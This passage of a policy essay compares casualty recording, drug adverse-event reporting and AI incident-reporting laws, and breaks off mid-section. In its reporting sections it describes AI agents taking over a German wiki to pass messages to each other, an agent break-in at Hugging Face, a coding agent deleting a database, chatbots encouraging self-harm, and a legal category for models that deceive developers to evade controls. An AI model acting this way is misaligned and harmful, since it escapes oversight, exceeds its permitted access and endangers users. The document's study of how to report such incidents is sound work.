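The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor says it published its first edition in May 1999 to coincide with the first meeting of the treaty's members, and has published each later edition before the annual meeting. Governments therefore arrive to discuss their progress when a recent independent account of it is already public.

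Work on the Monitor's 2025 edition, which covered casualties in 2024, ran from January to October. Researchers sent questionnaires to mine-action centres, UN staff and clearance charities, and were still receiving replies in August. In the 2026 round, the Monitor issued preliminary casualty figures in June. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Where can I find the most up-to-date information?* explains that the team updates its country profiles between June and October. A separate volume on cluster munitions appears in September, and the main survey follows in November or December. The Monitor invites governments to send corrections and includes them in later editions.

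This pace suits a treaty with an annual meeting, but it would be too slow for a new kind of AI fraud, because the criminals could have switched schemes twice before the survey appeared. A year does, however, leave enough time for hospital records and official replies to come in, unlike AIM's four days.

### How Airwars records a strike

Airwars works much faster and looks at each event more closely. The following strike is invented, but the steps come from Airwars' general method and its *Methodology note* (2023), written for Gaza.

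A bomb hits a house beside a mosque one evening. Within minutes a neighbourhood Facebook page posts that five people are dead. An hour later a local news agency reports eight dead. The next morning the Facebook page raises its count to ten and adds that two children are missing under the rubble.

An Arabic-speaking researcher finds these posts. The researcher has to recognise what a phrase implies as well as translate it, because people in Gaza rarely write that "the Israeli state" bombed a house. They use local expressions for the army, or name nobody because everyone assumes they know who was responsible. Airwars takes sources of any political allegiance, including propaganda channels run by armed groups, though it labels those clearly and does not vouch for them. The researcher archives each source in case the page later disappears.

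All the posts describe the same time and place, so Airwars treats them as one incident. If nobody knew the hour of the strike, Airwars might group its victims with others from the same period until better information arrived.

Next the team tries to place the strike on a map. The posts mention the mosque, which is easy to find on satellite images, but a strike reported "at the mosque" may have hit the house behind it. Airwars therefore calls a location exact only if it can match a photograph or video from the scene to satellite imagery, and it publishes the marked-up images so that others can check the match. Without such a match, the team uses the label "nearby landmark". If it knew less, it would give only the street, neighbourhood, town or province.

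Airwars takes the latest death toll from each source and publishes the lowest and highest. It ignores the Facebook page's first figure of five because the page later replaced it with ten. The agency reported eight, so Airwars records 8–10 civilians killed. It mentions the missing children in the written summary but leaves them out of the toll, since no source has said that they died. Airwars assumes that the dead are civilians unless a source says otherwise. If sources disagreed about whether they were civilians or fighters, it would set the minimum at zero for both groups.

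The researcher then compares the account with statements from the Israeli army and Palestinian armed groups, and Airwars grades the evidence on who was responsible and whether civilians were harmed. It publishes the record with the names it has found and blurs the pictures. Later it matches the names, where possible, to the lists of the dead that Gaza's health ministry releases.

Suppose that over the following months neighbours recover the children's bodies, the Facebook page reports it, and somebody uploads a video from the street.

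| | When first published | Three months later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civilians killed | 8–10 | 8–12 |
| Missing | 2, in the summary only | None |
| Location | Nearby landmark | Exact location |
| Victims named | 6 | 11, of whom 9 match the ministry's list |

The lower figure is still eight because the news agency never returned to the story, and under the rule as written its early count remains its latest figure. The higher figure is probably right in a case like this one, so a range of 8–12 does not mean that every number in it is equally likely. Airwars writes a short explanation of each range for this reason, and anyone who adds up the minimums across thousands of incidents loses those explanations.

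Airwars describes every record as a snapshot. Relatives can write in to correct a name, supply a photograph or ask for one to be removed. If strong evidence later shows that the dead were fighters, Airwars marks the incident as discounted.

Air forces publish their own strike data, but a grieving family often can't tell from it whether any entry refers to the strike that hit their house. The US-led coalition against Islamic State counted one aircraft hitting one vehicle as a single strike, and did the same when several aircraft dropped dozens of weapons on a compound. It generally gave the location as the largest town in the province, and Russia gave only the governorate. Airwars establishes the date, place and names first, which gives officials a specific claim to accept or reject and gives lawyers a starting point. Airwars does not litigate, but at its request the law clinic at Utrecht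 University completed a memo in June 2024 on how various legal proceedings could use its documentation.

### More cases than researchers

Documenting cases this way takes time. By January 2026 Airwars had identified more than 15,000 incidents of civilian harm in Gaza since October 2023 and had published just over 1,000 of them. The unpublished Gaza incidents outnumber all the incidents in its public archive, which covers every conflict it monitors. At the average pace of those 27 months, Airwars would need about thirty more years to publish the rest.

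Airwars can work faster if it requires less information per case or concentrates its staff. During the 40-day Iran war of 2026, it tracked about 1,000 incidents in 14 countries, and it released its findings on 19 June, according to its *Research* page. That is about 25 incidents a day, roughly the rate at which AIM adds entries without verifying them.

The backlog limits what anyone can conclude from the published Gaza incidents, because a reader can't tell how those thousand differ from the other fourteen thousand, though it doesn't make the individual records any worse. Somebody also had to choose which incidents to finish first. For AI, where nobody knows how many cases exist, a group that documented them to Airwars' standard would need to make the same choice much earlier and publish its reasons.

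### The 2026 argument for funding such work on AI

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 member states took part, and the meeting ended without a negotiated outcome document. Its co-chair, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, said the world now has principles for AI but lacks practical mechanisms to carry them out.

In an article addressed mainly to funders, the human rights group ICAAD argued that documenting AI harm is one of the missing mechanisms and that small groups are already doing it on very little money. It drew on a preliminary report by the UN's scientific panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, which found that AI systems make errors with complete confidence and that people trust machines too readily. In an agency that can dock wages or take children into care, those two problems together can ruin people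 who have no idea why it is happening. ICAAD also argued that regulators can't be the only check, because governments depend on contracts with the same few companies whose lobbying shapes the rules. It wants funders to pay civil-society groups to monitor, litigate and obtain remedies, above all in poorer countries.

At the Dialogue, Zach Lampell of the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law made a related demand for a guaranteed right to remedy, so that people can contest decisions made with AI and an identifiable person remains answerable for them. This right would also help documentation, because each challenge would create a record.

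ICAAD illustrates its argument with three scandals, in Australia, the Netherlands and the United States, and concludes that in effect "civil society was the accountability system." It has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes for such funding itself. It also uses "civil society" broadly. Victoria Legal Aid, which brought the decisive Australian case, runs largely on public money, and much of the American evidence came from newsrooms, including *The Washington Post*. The three cases show that outsiders can succeed and how they did it, but not how often they succeed, because a scandal that nobody documented can't be on the list.

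### What is missing when the harm comes from AI

Much of the casualty recorders' method depends on evidence that AI harm often lacks. A researcher can find the ruins of a bombed building on a satellite image a year later, but the log of a chatbot conversation may exist only in the user's account and on the company's servers. Screenshots are easy to fake. Asking the chatbot the same question again proves little, because its answers vary and the company may have changed the model since.

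Corroboration is the hardest part of Airwars' method to apply to AI incidents. Several neighbours can see the same explosion, and Airwars compares their accounts. Often the only witness to what a chatbot told somebody is that person, who in the worst cases has died. Twenty newspapers may cover the family's lawsuit, but their stories all rest on one complaint. The AIID is right to merge them into one incident, but this provides none of the cross-checking that Airwars gets from merging posts by separate witnesses.

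The people harmed may not know that AI was involved. Everyone in the street knows when a bomb falls, but a job applicant whose CV was scored too low by software gets the same email as any other rejected candidate. The applicant posts nothing about an algorithm, so a researcher has nothing to search for. Even when Airwars can locate a strike to the building, the crater doesn't show whether software helped to pick the target.

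Airwars names the dead to honour them and to answer denials. But many people harmed by AI are alive and would rather not be identified, such as a woman whose face someone has put into a pornographic video, or a pensioner who sent his savings to a scammer. In these cases "do no harm", the first of the recorders' principles, supports the AIID's practice of describing a class of victims without naming them.

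Local-language work, by contrast, transfers easily to AI incidents. The AIID's search of south-eastern European news and fact-checking sites found frauds that its English-language sources had missed for two years or more. An Albanian speaker with a few weeks to spare can do the same wherever people complain online. Where the harm is hidden, outsiders can investigate through court cases, complaints, records requests and patient journalism.

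### Flock's search logs

The American example shows how much outsiders can learn from a log once they obtain it. Flock Safety sells automated licence plate readers, cameras whose software reads the plate of each passing car. The cameras operate in more than 6,000 communities and feed a searchable national record of where vehicles have been. The system logs each police search, along with the reason the officer typed in.

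Police forces hold copies of these logs, and people could request them under American public-records laws. According to ICAAD, a privacy coalition in Colorado worked through public records, while investigative newsrooms examined the logs. Journalists found that local police had been searching on behalf of federal immigration authorities, and traced more than 4,000 such lookups through the records of one Illinois department. *The Washington Post* identified at least 50 officers who had been charged with or accused of using the data for personal reasons, most often to follow women they had been in relationships with. In June 2026 it emerged that public search engines had indexed officers' stated reasons for searching and, in some cases, the plates. At least 53 cities in 20 states have since cancelled their contracts.

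By Airwars' standards, the lookups are unusually good evidence, because the system recorded the time, agency and stated purpose of each one before anyone had a reason to dispute it. Unlike a casualty record, though, a logged search does not establish harm. It shows that somebody looked for a car, but not whether an arrest followed or whether the driver ever found out, so 4,000 lookups cannot be counted as 4,000 people harmed. The accusations against individual officers are closer to incidents because each has an identifiable victim, although in those cases the cameras worked as designed and a person misused the results. An AIID editor would probably still accept them, because an officer could not have followed a former partner's car across a city from a desk without the plate readers.

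### How a legal challenge ended Robodebt

A lawsuit was decisive in the Australian case. From July 2015, a government scheme known as Robodebt demanded that welfare recipients repay money they supposedly owed. It used an averaging rule, not AI in the usual sense. For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 in a year, all of it in 13 fortnights of work at A$2,000 each, and honestly claim benefits in the other 13, when she earned nothing. The scheme would take her annual income from the tax records and spread it evenly across 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. She would then seem to have earned wages in fortnights when she had reported none, and the system would generate a debt notice. The scheme raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people.

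Those people knew something was wrong because they had a letter with a sum on it, but no single recipient could see that the same faulty calculation lay behind all the letters. Victoria Legal Aid's challenge forced the government to seek advice from its solicitor-general, who confirmed that the scheme was unlawful. It stopped in November 2019. A class action by the law firm Gordon Legal then won redress. Here a lawsuit tied many separate complaints to one cause, as merging reports does for Airwars, but it took more than four years.

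Of the three cases, the Dutch benefits scandal most clearly involves AI, because the tax authority used a self-learning system to flag likely fraud. The AIID has a single record for the whole scandal. ICAAD reports that around 26,000 families were wrongly accused, and that dual nationals and ethnic minorities were disproportionately affected. It credits journalists, lawyers and the parents themselves with exposing the scandal.

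In all three cases a public authority used the system, which helped a great deal. Public bodies have to answer records requests and justify their decisions in court, and the two benefits agencies wrote to the people they were harming. A company that runs a chatbot or screens job applicants has much weaker duties to outsiders. European law lets people ask a company for the personal data it holds on them, but somebody has to suspect the company first. The record so far therefore supports funding independent documentation of AI more strongly in government than in private companies. A researcher may spend months on a company's case and still not see the log that would settle it. A lawsuit can force the company to hand over such a log, but only for the people who sue.

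Robodebt also gives reason not to rely on outsiders alone. In November 2014, eight months before the scheme began, internal lawyers had advised that it did not comply with the legislation. Further legal advice in August 2018 was the same, but the letters kept going out for another fifteen months.

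## The case for reporting by companies, professionals and users

Government lawyers knew that Robodebt was unlawful five years before outsiders forced it to stop. Supporters of official reporting channels point to cases like this, in which the people who run a system learn of a problem first and keep it to themselves. They want those people to have a duty, or at least an easy way, to tell a public body. They also want that body to collect reports, as drug regulators do, from users and from professionals such as doctors, who see harm that neither the company nor the press knows about.

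*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known proposal for AI. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill. It recommends that government run a reporting system for "adverse events", the term drug regulators use for anything bad that happens to a patient on a medicine. AI developers would have to report certain harms, and users could if they wished. Reports can describe failures that nobody thought to test for before release, so the regulator doesn't have to list every danger in advance. The system would burden companies only when something went wrong.

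*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, makes much the same proposal in more detail, and three of its four authors also worked on the California report. It adds that a regulator with little money can't inspect AI companies but can receive their reports. The US government's AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while Amazon alone had put $4 billion into the AI company Anthropic. Both proposals would begin with a short list of severe harms that developers must report and leave milder ones to voluntary reporting, because a long list would overwhelm the regulator with trivial cases. Legislators can lengthen the list later, just as California has amended its data breach law several times to cover new kinds of sensitive information.

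Companies also hold evidence that nobody else can see, especially about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser. If an agent sends a user's private data to a stranger, the cause might be a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, a fault in the software around the model or the model's misreading of the request. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools to tell these causes apart. Public databases usually contain none of this information.

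Companies also miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in cloud services that run generative AI, in which people reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. This supports giving users a way to report incidents too.

Bommasani and colleagues concede that compliance with compulsory reporting can be poor, as it has been for vaccine reactions, and that somebody has to read the reports. One estimate puts the cost of the new US scheme for reporting cyberattacks in the billions of dollars over ten years. They also suggest letting a developer skip some compulsory reports if it tested its model thoroughly before release and published a summary. This seems mistaken, because the main reason for collecting reports is to catch what testing missed.

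### From a doctor's suspicion to a signal

In the United States, drug manufacturers must report harmful reactions to the FDA, while reporting is voluntary for everyone else, including doctors, pharmacists and patients. Gailmard and colleagues trace the companies' duty to amendments that Congress passed in 1962, the year after the thalidomide disaster came to light. A company that learns of a serious reaction not listed on the drug's label has 15 days to tell the FDA, and it sends less urgent cases in periodic batches. Health professionals who report have some protection from lawsuits. Some other countries require doctors to report, but doctors everywhere report only a small fraction of the reactions they see.

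A drug reaction report is valid if it includes a reporter, a patient, a reaction and a suspect product. But a report with only those four items is almost useless, because a reviewer can't tell whether the patient fell ill before or after taking the drug. Good reports add the dates, the dose, the patient's other illnesses and medicines, and what happened when the patient stopped taking the drug. Coders translate the description of the reaction into a standard medical vocabulary, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same reaction.

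Next the regulator removes duplicates. The patient, the hospital and the manufacturer can all report the same reaction, and so can a second manufacturer if the patient was taking two suspect drugs. The reports rarely include a name, so software compares age, sex, dates, drugs and reactions. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's program gives more weight to matches on unusual details. Two reports of the same rare blood disorder on the same date probably describe one patient, unlike two reports of nausea in 60-year-old women.

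Software then searches the cleaned database for drugs and reactions that appear together more often than expected. This produces far more pairs than anyone can investigate, so reviewers start with the serious and unfamiliar ones and read the underlying reports. They check whether the reaction began after the first dose, faded when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned if the patient tried it again. They also consider whether the patient's illness or another medicine could explain the reaction. Regulators have formal categories for grading the strength of the link. If the evidence supports a link, they can ask for a study, add a warning to the label or, occasionally, take the drug off the market.

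### The proportional reporting ratio

Regulators rarely know a drug's true rate of harm, but they can check whether a reaction takes up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug. The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, compares that share with the reaction's share of the reports about all other drugs:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

The letters stand for numbers of reports, shown here with invented figures for a Drug C and sudden hearing loss.

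| | Hearing loss | Any other reaction | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug C | a = 20 | b = 380 | 400 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 | 100,000 |

Hearing loss makes up 20 of Drug C's 400 reports (5 per cent) but 1 per cent of the reports about other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 5 ÷ 1, or 5.

The usual thresholds come from a 2001 paper by Evans, Waller and Davis on British reports. They treated a drug-reaction pair as a possible signal if it had at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far a count is from what chance would produce. If hearing loss were no more common for Drug C than in the database as a whole, about four of its 400 reports would mention it. The actual count is 20, which gives a chi-squared value of about 59, so Drug C passes all three tests. The FDA and the Uppsala Monitoring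 Centre use related formulas that move the ratio closer to 1 when there are few reports, because two or three coincidences can otherwise make a rarely used drug look alarming.

A ratio of 5 doesn't mean that Drug C makes hearing loss five times as likely. Doctors may prescribe it mainly for ear infections, which can themselves cause hearing loss. A television programme may have prompted most of the 20 reports. A regulator that screens many thousands of pairs will also find some that cross the thresholds by chance.

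A low ratio does not prove that a drug is safe either. Suppose a newspaper warns that Drug C causes nausea, and 1,600 more people report it. Hearing loss now makes up 20 of 2,000 reports, or 1 per cent, and the ratio falls from 5 to 1, although the same number of people have lost their hearing.

### Thalidomide and Vioxx

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for sleeplessness and nausea. Some of their babies were born with shortened or missing limbs, a deformity most doctors never saw in their careers. In 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, separately linked the deformity to the drug. McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that about 1.5 per cent of babies ordinarily had a congenital abnormality, but he was seeing severe ones in almost 20 per cent of those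 whose mothers had taken thalidomide. The German manufacturer withdrew the drug that November.

Two alert doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects without a reporting system or any statistics beyond a percentage. But this took four years, and around 10,000 children were harmed. A central office that received reports of every affected birth would probably have noticed the link sooner.

Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) went on the American market in 1999. Many of its users were older people with arthritis, and it raised their risk of heart attacks, which are already common at that age. In the trial that led to its withdrawal in 2004, about 2,600 people took either Vioxx or a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred in 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo, or 1.50 a year for every 100 patients against 0.78. A doctor with 50 such patients on Vioxx would have seen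 about one extra case every three years and could not have told which case was the extra one.

David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. That is far more people than thalidomide harmed, but when a 70-year-old heavy smoker has a heart attack, the doctor has little reason to find it strange and seldom thinks to report the painkiller. Heart attacks also appear often in reports about other medicines that older people take, which raises the denominator of the PRR and makes any one drug harder to pick out. The trial exposed the problem because it had a comparison group.

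### Which AI harms would stand out

Some AI harms are as distinctive as the birth defects caused by thalidomide. If a lawyer's filing cites cases that don't exist, the judge can suspect a chatbot without any statistics. An AI agent that breaks out of its test environment and attacks another company is even more unusual. A handful of such reports is enough to start an investigation, so a reporting system suits these harms well, provided that somebody notices them and reports them.

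Fraud and suicide, like heart attacks, are common and often happen without any AI involvement. Nearly 50,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If half of them had used a chatbot in the month before they died, that would be about 25,000 deaths a year following chatbot use, and many or most of them would have happened anyway. Chatbots may also have talked some people out of suicide, and those people would never appear in a database of harm. Reports alone therefore can't show whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent.

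Nothing about a heart attack shows that Vioxx caused it, but a chat log may show that a chatbot suggested a suicide method or urged the user not to tell anyone. This evidence can make a single case persuasive, which is a good reason to collect such cases with their logs. But the cases don't show how often such conversations happen, or whether the latest version of the product is worse than the one before.

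Fraud victims often can't tell whether the voice on the telephone was cloned. A bank's fraud team sees hundreds of cases and could spot a pattern, as a hospital doctor can, and a coroner could do the same for deaths. But none of the AI laws and bills described below requires banks or coroners to report.

The PRR would also work badly for chatbots. It compares one product with everything else in the database. A drug database holds thousands of unrelated medicines, but an AI database might consist largely of reports about half a dozen chatbots. If all of them handled suicidal users equally badly, each would score about 1 and none would stand out. A company can also change the model behind a chatbot overnight, whereas a drug keeps the same ingredients from year to year. Reports would have to record the date and the model version, which users seldom know.

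### The AI laws in December 2026

The European Union and two American states now require reporting only from companies that develop AI. Bills in the US Congress would add a federal scheme.

| | Who reports what | To whom | How fast | Do reports become public? | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models: serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
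| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems: serious incidents | Authorities in the country where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No duty to publish | Probably no practical effect before December 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models: critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Not individually; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
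| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models: critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No duty to publish | Applies from January 2027 |
| US bill H.R. 9333 | Volunteers: vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | No deadline | Would set up a national database | Bill before the House of Representatives |

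The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition mainly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses.

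Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission accepts as a way of complying, turns the requirement to report "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines, such as five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that companies that sign the code must also track possible incidents throughout a model's life and correct what went wrong, and that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

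The EU's AI Office made its first formal demands for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Fortune (2026) reports that the EU was then adding 38 people to the office and had opened confidential channels through which technology workers and users can report illegal conduct. These steps bring the EU a little closer to the drug system, although a user whose chatbot gave dangerous advice may not know whether anyone broke the law.

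The European Commission's *Article 73* covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in policing, hiring and schools. Its procedure resembles the one for drugs, including the 15-day limit. A company can send an incomplete report first and fill in the rest later. It must investigate, and until it has told the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could hamper their search for the cause. Without that rule, a company could replace a faulty model before anyone had examined it, which outside researchers can't prevent. The authority then has seven days to act and must inform the Commission at once.

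A drug company must report a serious reaction whether or not it believes the drug caused it. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, however, harm counts as a serious incident only if the AI system caused it, directly or indirectly, so the company has to form a view on the cause before it knows whether it must report. The Act is stricter about deaths, which a company must report as soon as it suspects a link. A harm like that of Vioxx, where each case has another plausible explanation, could go unreported for years without anyone breaking the AI rule.

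The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) names early warning and accountability as aims of the reporting duty, but the duty currently achieves neither. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, delayed most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the rules that Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists as postponed. But those rules include the ones that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 probably binds nobody until they apply.

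California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, three months after Newsom received the report he had commissioned. It applies to developers of frontier models, which the law defines as those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and the result is death or injury;
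- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and the result is death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Only the last item on this list covers an event that has not yet harmed anyone, so a company whose model weights were stolen would have nothing to report until someone was hurt. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The law lets members of the public report a critical safety incident, but few of them would be in a position to see one.

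New York's RAISE Act originally set its own threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that legislators replaced it with California's definition in the final version. Governor Kathy Hochul announced a 72-hour reporting limit when she signed the act in December 2025, much shorter than California's 15 days.

### The agents on a German wiki

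The EU's system had an awkward early test in 2026, when OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months, writing about 18,000 posts and using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September and later filed an incident report with the Commission, whose spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

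The date matters because the incident happened in the spring and the law requires a report without undue delay. But the delay may not have broken any rule. The agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if any. TNW also notes uncertainty about whether the law covers unreleased models. Article 55's duties apply once a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was internal and never released.

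*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for incomplete answers. So the Act gives the Commission some power even where the duty to report is in doubt, but only once it has heard of an incident.

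Supporters of reporting hope to learn early about incidents like the wiki takeover, because the behaviour was new and alarming and had not yet hurt anyone. The company's own monitoring had missed it.

### Harm below the threshold

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) makes the main objection to these laws, arguing that the EU's definition excludes many harms that are serious by common-sense standards. It also argues that the state laws are narrower still, because they bind only a handful of companies and cover only extreme events.

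The objection is easy to test on incidents that the AIID added this spring. If the facial recognition error that reportedly put a Tennessee woman in jail happened in Europe once the high-risk rules apply, the system's supplier would probably have to report it as a breach of fundamental rights. California's law would not cover it, because a facial recognition program is not a frontier model. The teenager's overdose, allegedly linked to advice from ChatGPT, might fall under Article 55, which covers deaths that a model causes indirectly. California's law would not cover the death, since nobody stole the model or lost control of it and the law's test for a catastrophe requires more than 50 victims. The coding agent that reportedly deleted a database might have done serious harm to property under the European rules, but it injured nobody, so California's law would not require a report. A developer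 whose image generator worked as intended would seldom hear of the 22 scams with synthetic media.

Legislators are reasonably following the advice of Bommasani and colleagues, who recommended a narrow start because over-inclusive criteria in other fields had buried the useful reports. But a start this narrow gives a regulator little to learn from. Drug companies report individual cases of serious illness, and patterns emerge from thousands of them. If California receives three reports a year, its officials can investigate each one thoroughly, but they won't find patterns that nobody suspected, which was the main attraction of adverse event reporting.

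Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn from AI incident reports. Of the eleven reporting systems that Gailmard and colleagues compare, the FDA's drug and device databases are among those open to the public, which lets groups such as the Institute for Safe Medication Practices analyse the data themselves. The confidential American system for aviation safety at least releases anonymised reports. The pragmatic framework finds no obligation to publish AI reports in either Europe or the American states, and in Europe nobody has to combine the reports sent to the AI Office with those sent to national authorities. California's yearly summaries will help a little, but with so few companies involved, officials may find it hard to be specific without revealing which one they mean.

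### Starting with security

McGregor, the AIID's founder, advises governments to collect AI security incidents first, label them clearly as such, and widen the scope once they have the staff and habits to do so. He argues that governments already know how to share data on security flaws, through arrangements such as the numbered list of software vulnerabilities that inspired the AIID, and that companies broadly accept this. It is much harder to win political support for a database of harms, because every entry could help somebody sue. Until governments widen the scope, he sees companies' complaint files and bug reports as an underused substitute for incident records.

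H.R. 9333 fits this plan fairly well. Deborah Ross, a Democrat, introduced it on 18 June 2026 with one Republican and one Democratic co-sponsor, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026). The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* says NIST would consult the federal cybersecurity agency and run a voluntary programme for reporting flaws, with shared definitions and a national database. McGregor welcomes the bill because it defines safety incidents as well as security ones, so the programme could expand later. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

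A rival bill, H.R. 9477, would make reporting compulsory. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, explains that developers of the most advanced models would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. They would have seven days, according to PYMNTS, and the department would have to pass the most serious cases to Congress within 48 hours. Penalties could reach $2 million per violation, according to PolicyRisk, and each further day would count as another violation. In return, material that a company created only to prepare its report could not serve as evidence against it. Moran is a Republican, and two Democrats joined him as co-sponsors in August. A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, also has sponsors from both parties and has been before two House committees since 23 July, as LegiScan's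 *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows.

Starting with security would let people report problems without waiting for someone to be harmed, an advantage McGregor doesn't mention. Security specialists already report weaknesses before anyone exploits them. It was unclear how the EU's harm-based deadlines applied to the takeover of the German wiki, but a security team would have logged it on the first day as unauthorised use of someone else's website.

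The drawback of starting with security is that most of the worst documented harms to individuals have nothing to do with it. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager has not been hacked, and neither has a benefits system that wrongly accuses a family of fraud. McGregor intends these to come later. In 1938, after an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people, Congress first required manufacturers to show that their drugs were safe. It required them to report adverse reactions only after the thalidomide disaster. If AI follows the same course, a doctor or coroner in the United States who suspects that a chatbot contributed to a death may wait a long time for an official AI database that accepts such cases.

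## The case for measuring rates of harm

If American coroners could report chatbot-related deaths to an official database, the number of recorded deaths would jump even if chatbots had become no more dangerous. Public trackers already have this problem. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that incidents in the AIID rose 50 per cent year on year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Atherton attributes part of the rise to closer media attention.

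Isaak Mengesha, the AIID's founder Sean McGregor and five colleagues propose a way round this in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. They argue that a count mixes three quantities, which in effect multiply together:

recorded cases = exposure × harm per use × share of harms that somebody records

A 50 per cent rise in recorded cases could come from any one of these alone, or from a rise of about 15 per cent in each. A regulator has good reason to investigate a product that has become more harmful per use, but much less reason to investigate one that journalists have merely started to notice.

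### A question in four parts

The method starts with a precisely worded question that must name a subject (who or what is at risk), an opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), a risk event (what the analyst will count) and a timeframe. The initials spell SORT. Ledford's two very different totals for harm to workers show why the wording matters. Under SORT, Ledford would have had to decide before searching whether an engineer under pressure to build AI was a worker at risk and whether a future threat was an event.

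The analyst then estimates total harm and exposure for two consecutive periods, using the best evidence available:

1. An authoritative source gives the number directly, as compulsory crash filings do.
2. If no such source exists, the analyst combines partial sources into an estimate.
3. If the public data can't support even a rough estimate, experts suggest a plausible range.
4. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains.

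Mengesha and colleagues treat abstention as a finding because it shows which number is missing. The trackers mainly provide a lower bound on the harm estimate, since the true total can't be lower than the number of recorded cases.

Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate for each period. The directions of the rate and of exposure determine which of four classes the question belongs to. If either direction is unclear, the question goes in a fifth class, Unclassifiable.

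| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

A comparison between two periods can be accurate even when the estimate for each is too low. If people record one harm in twenty in both years, both estimates are too low by the same factor, so the trend is still right. The comparison becomes unreliable if recording habits change between the two years.

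### Chatbots and self-harm

The main worked case covers conversations in which American users ask a chatbot for help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It counts those in which the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. The totals below are therefore numbers of such conversations, and many of the people involved may have come to no physical harm.

No public source gives these numbers, so Mengesha and colleagues built them from partial ones:

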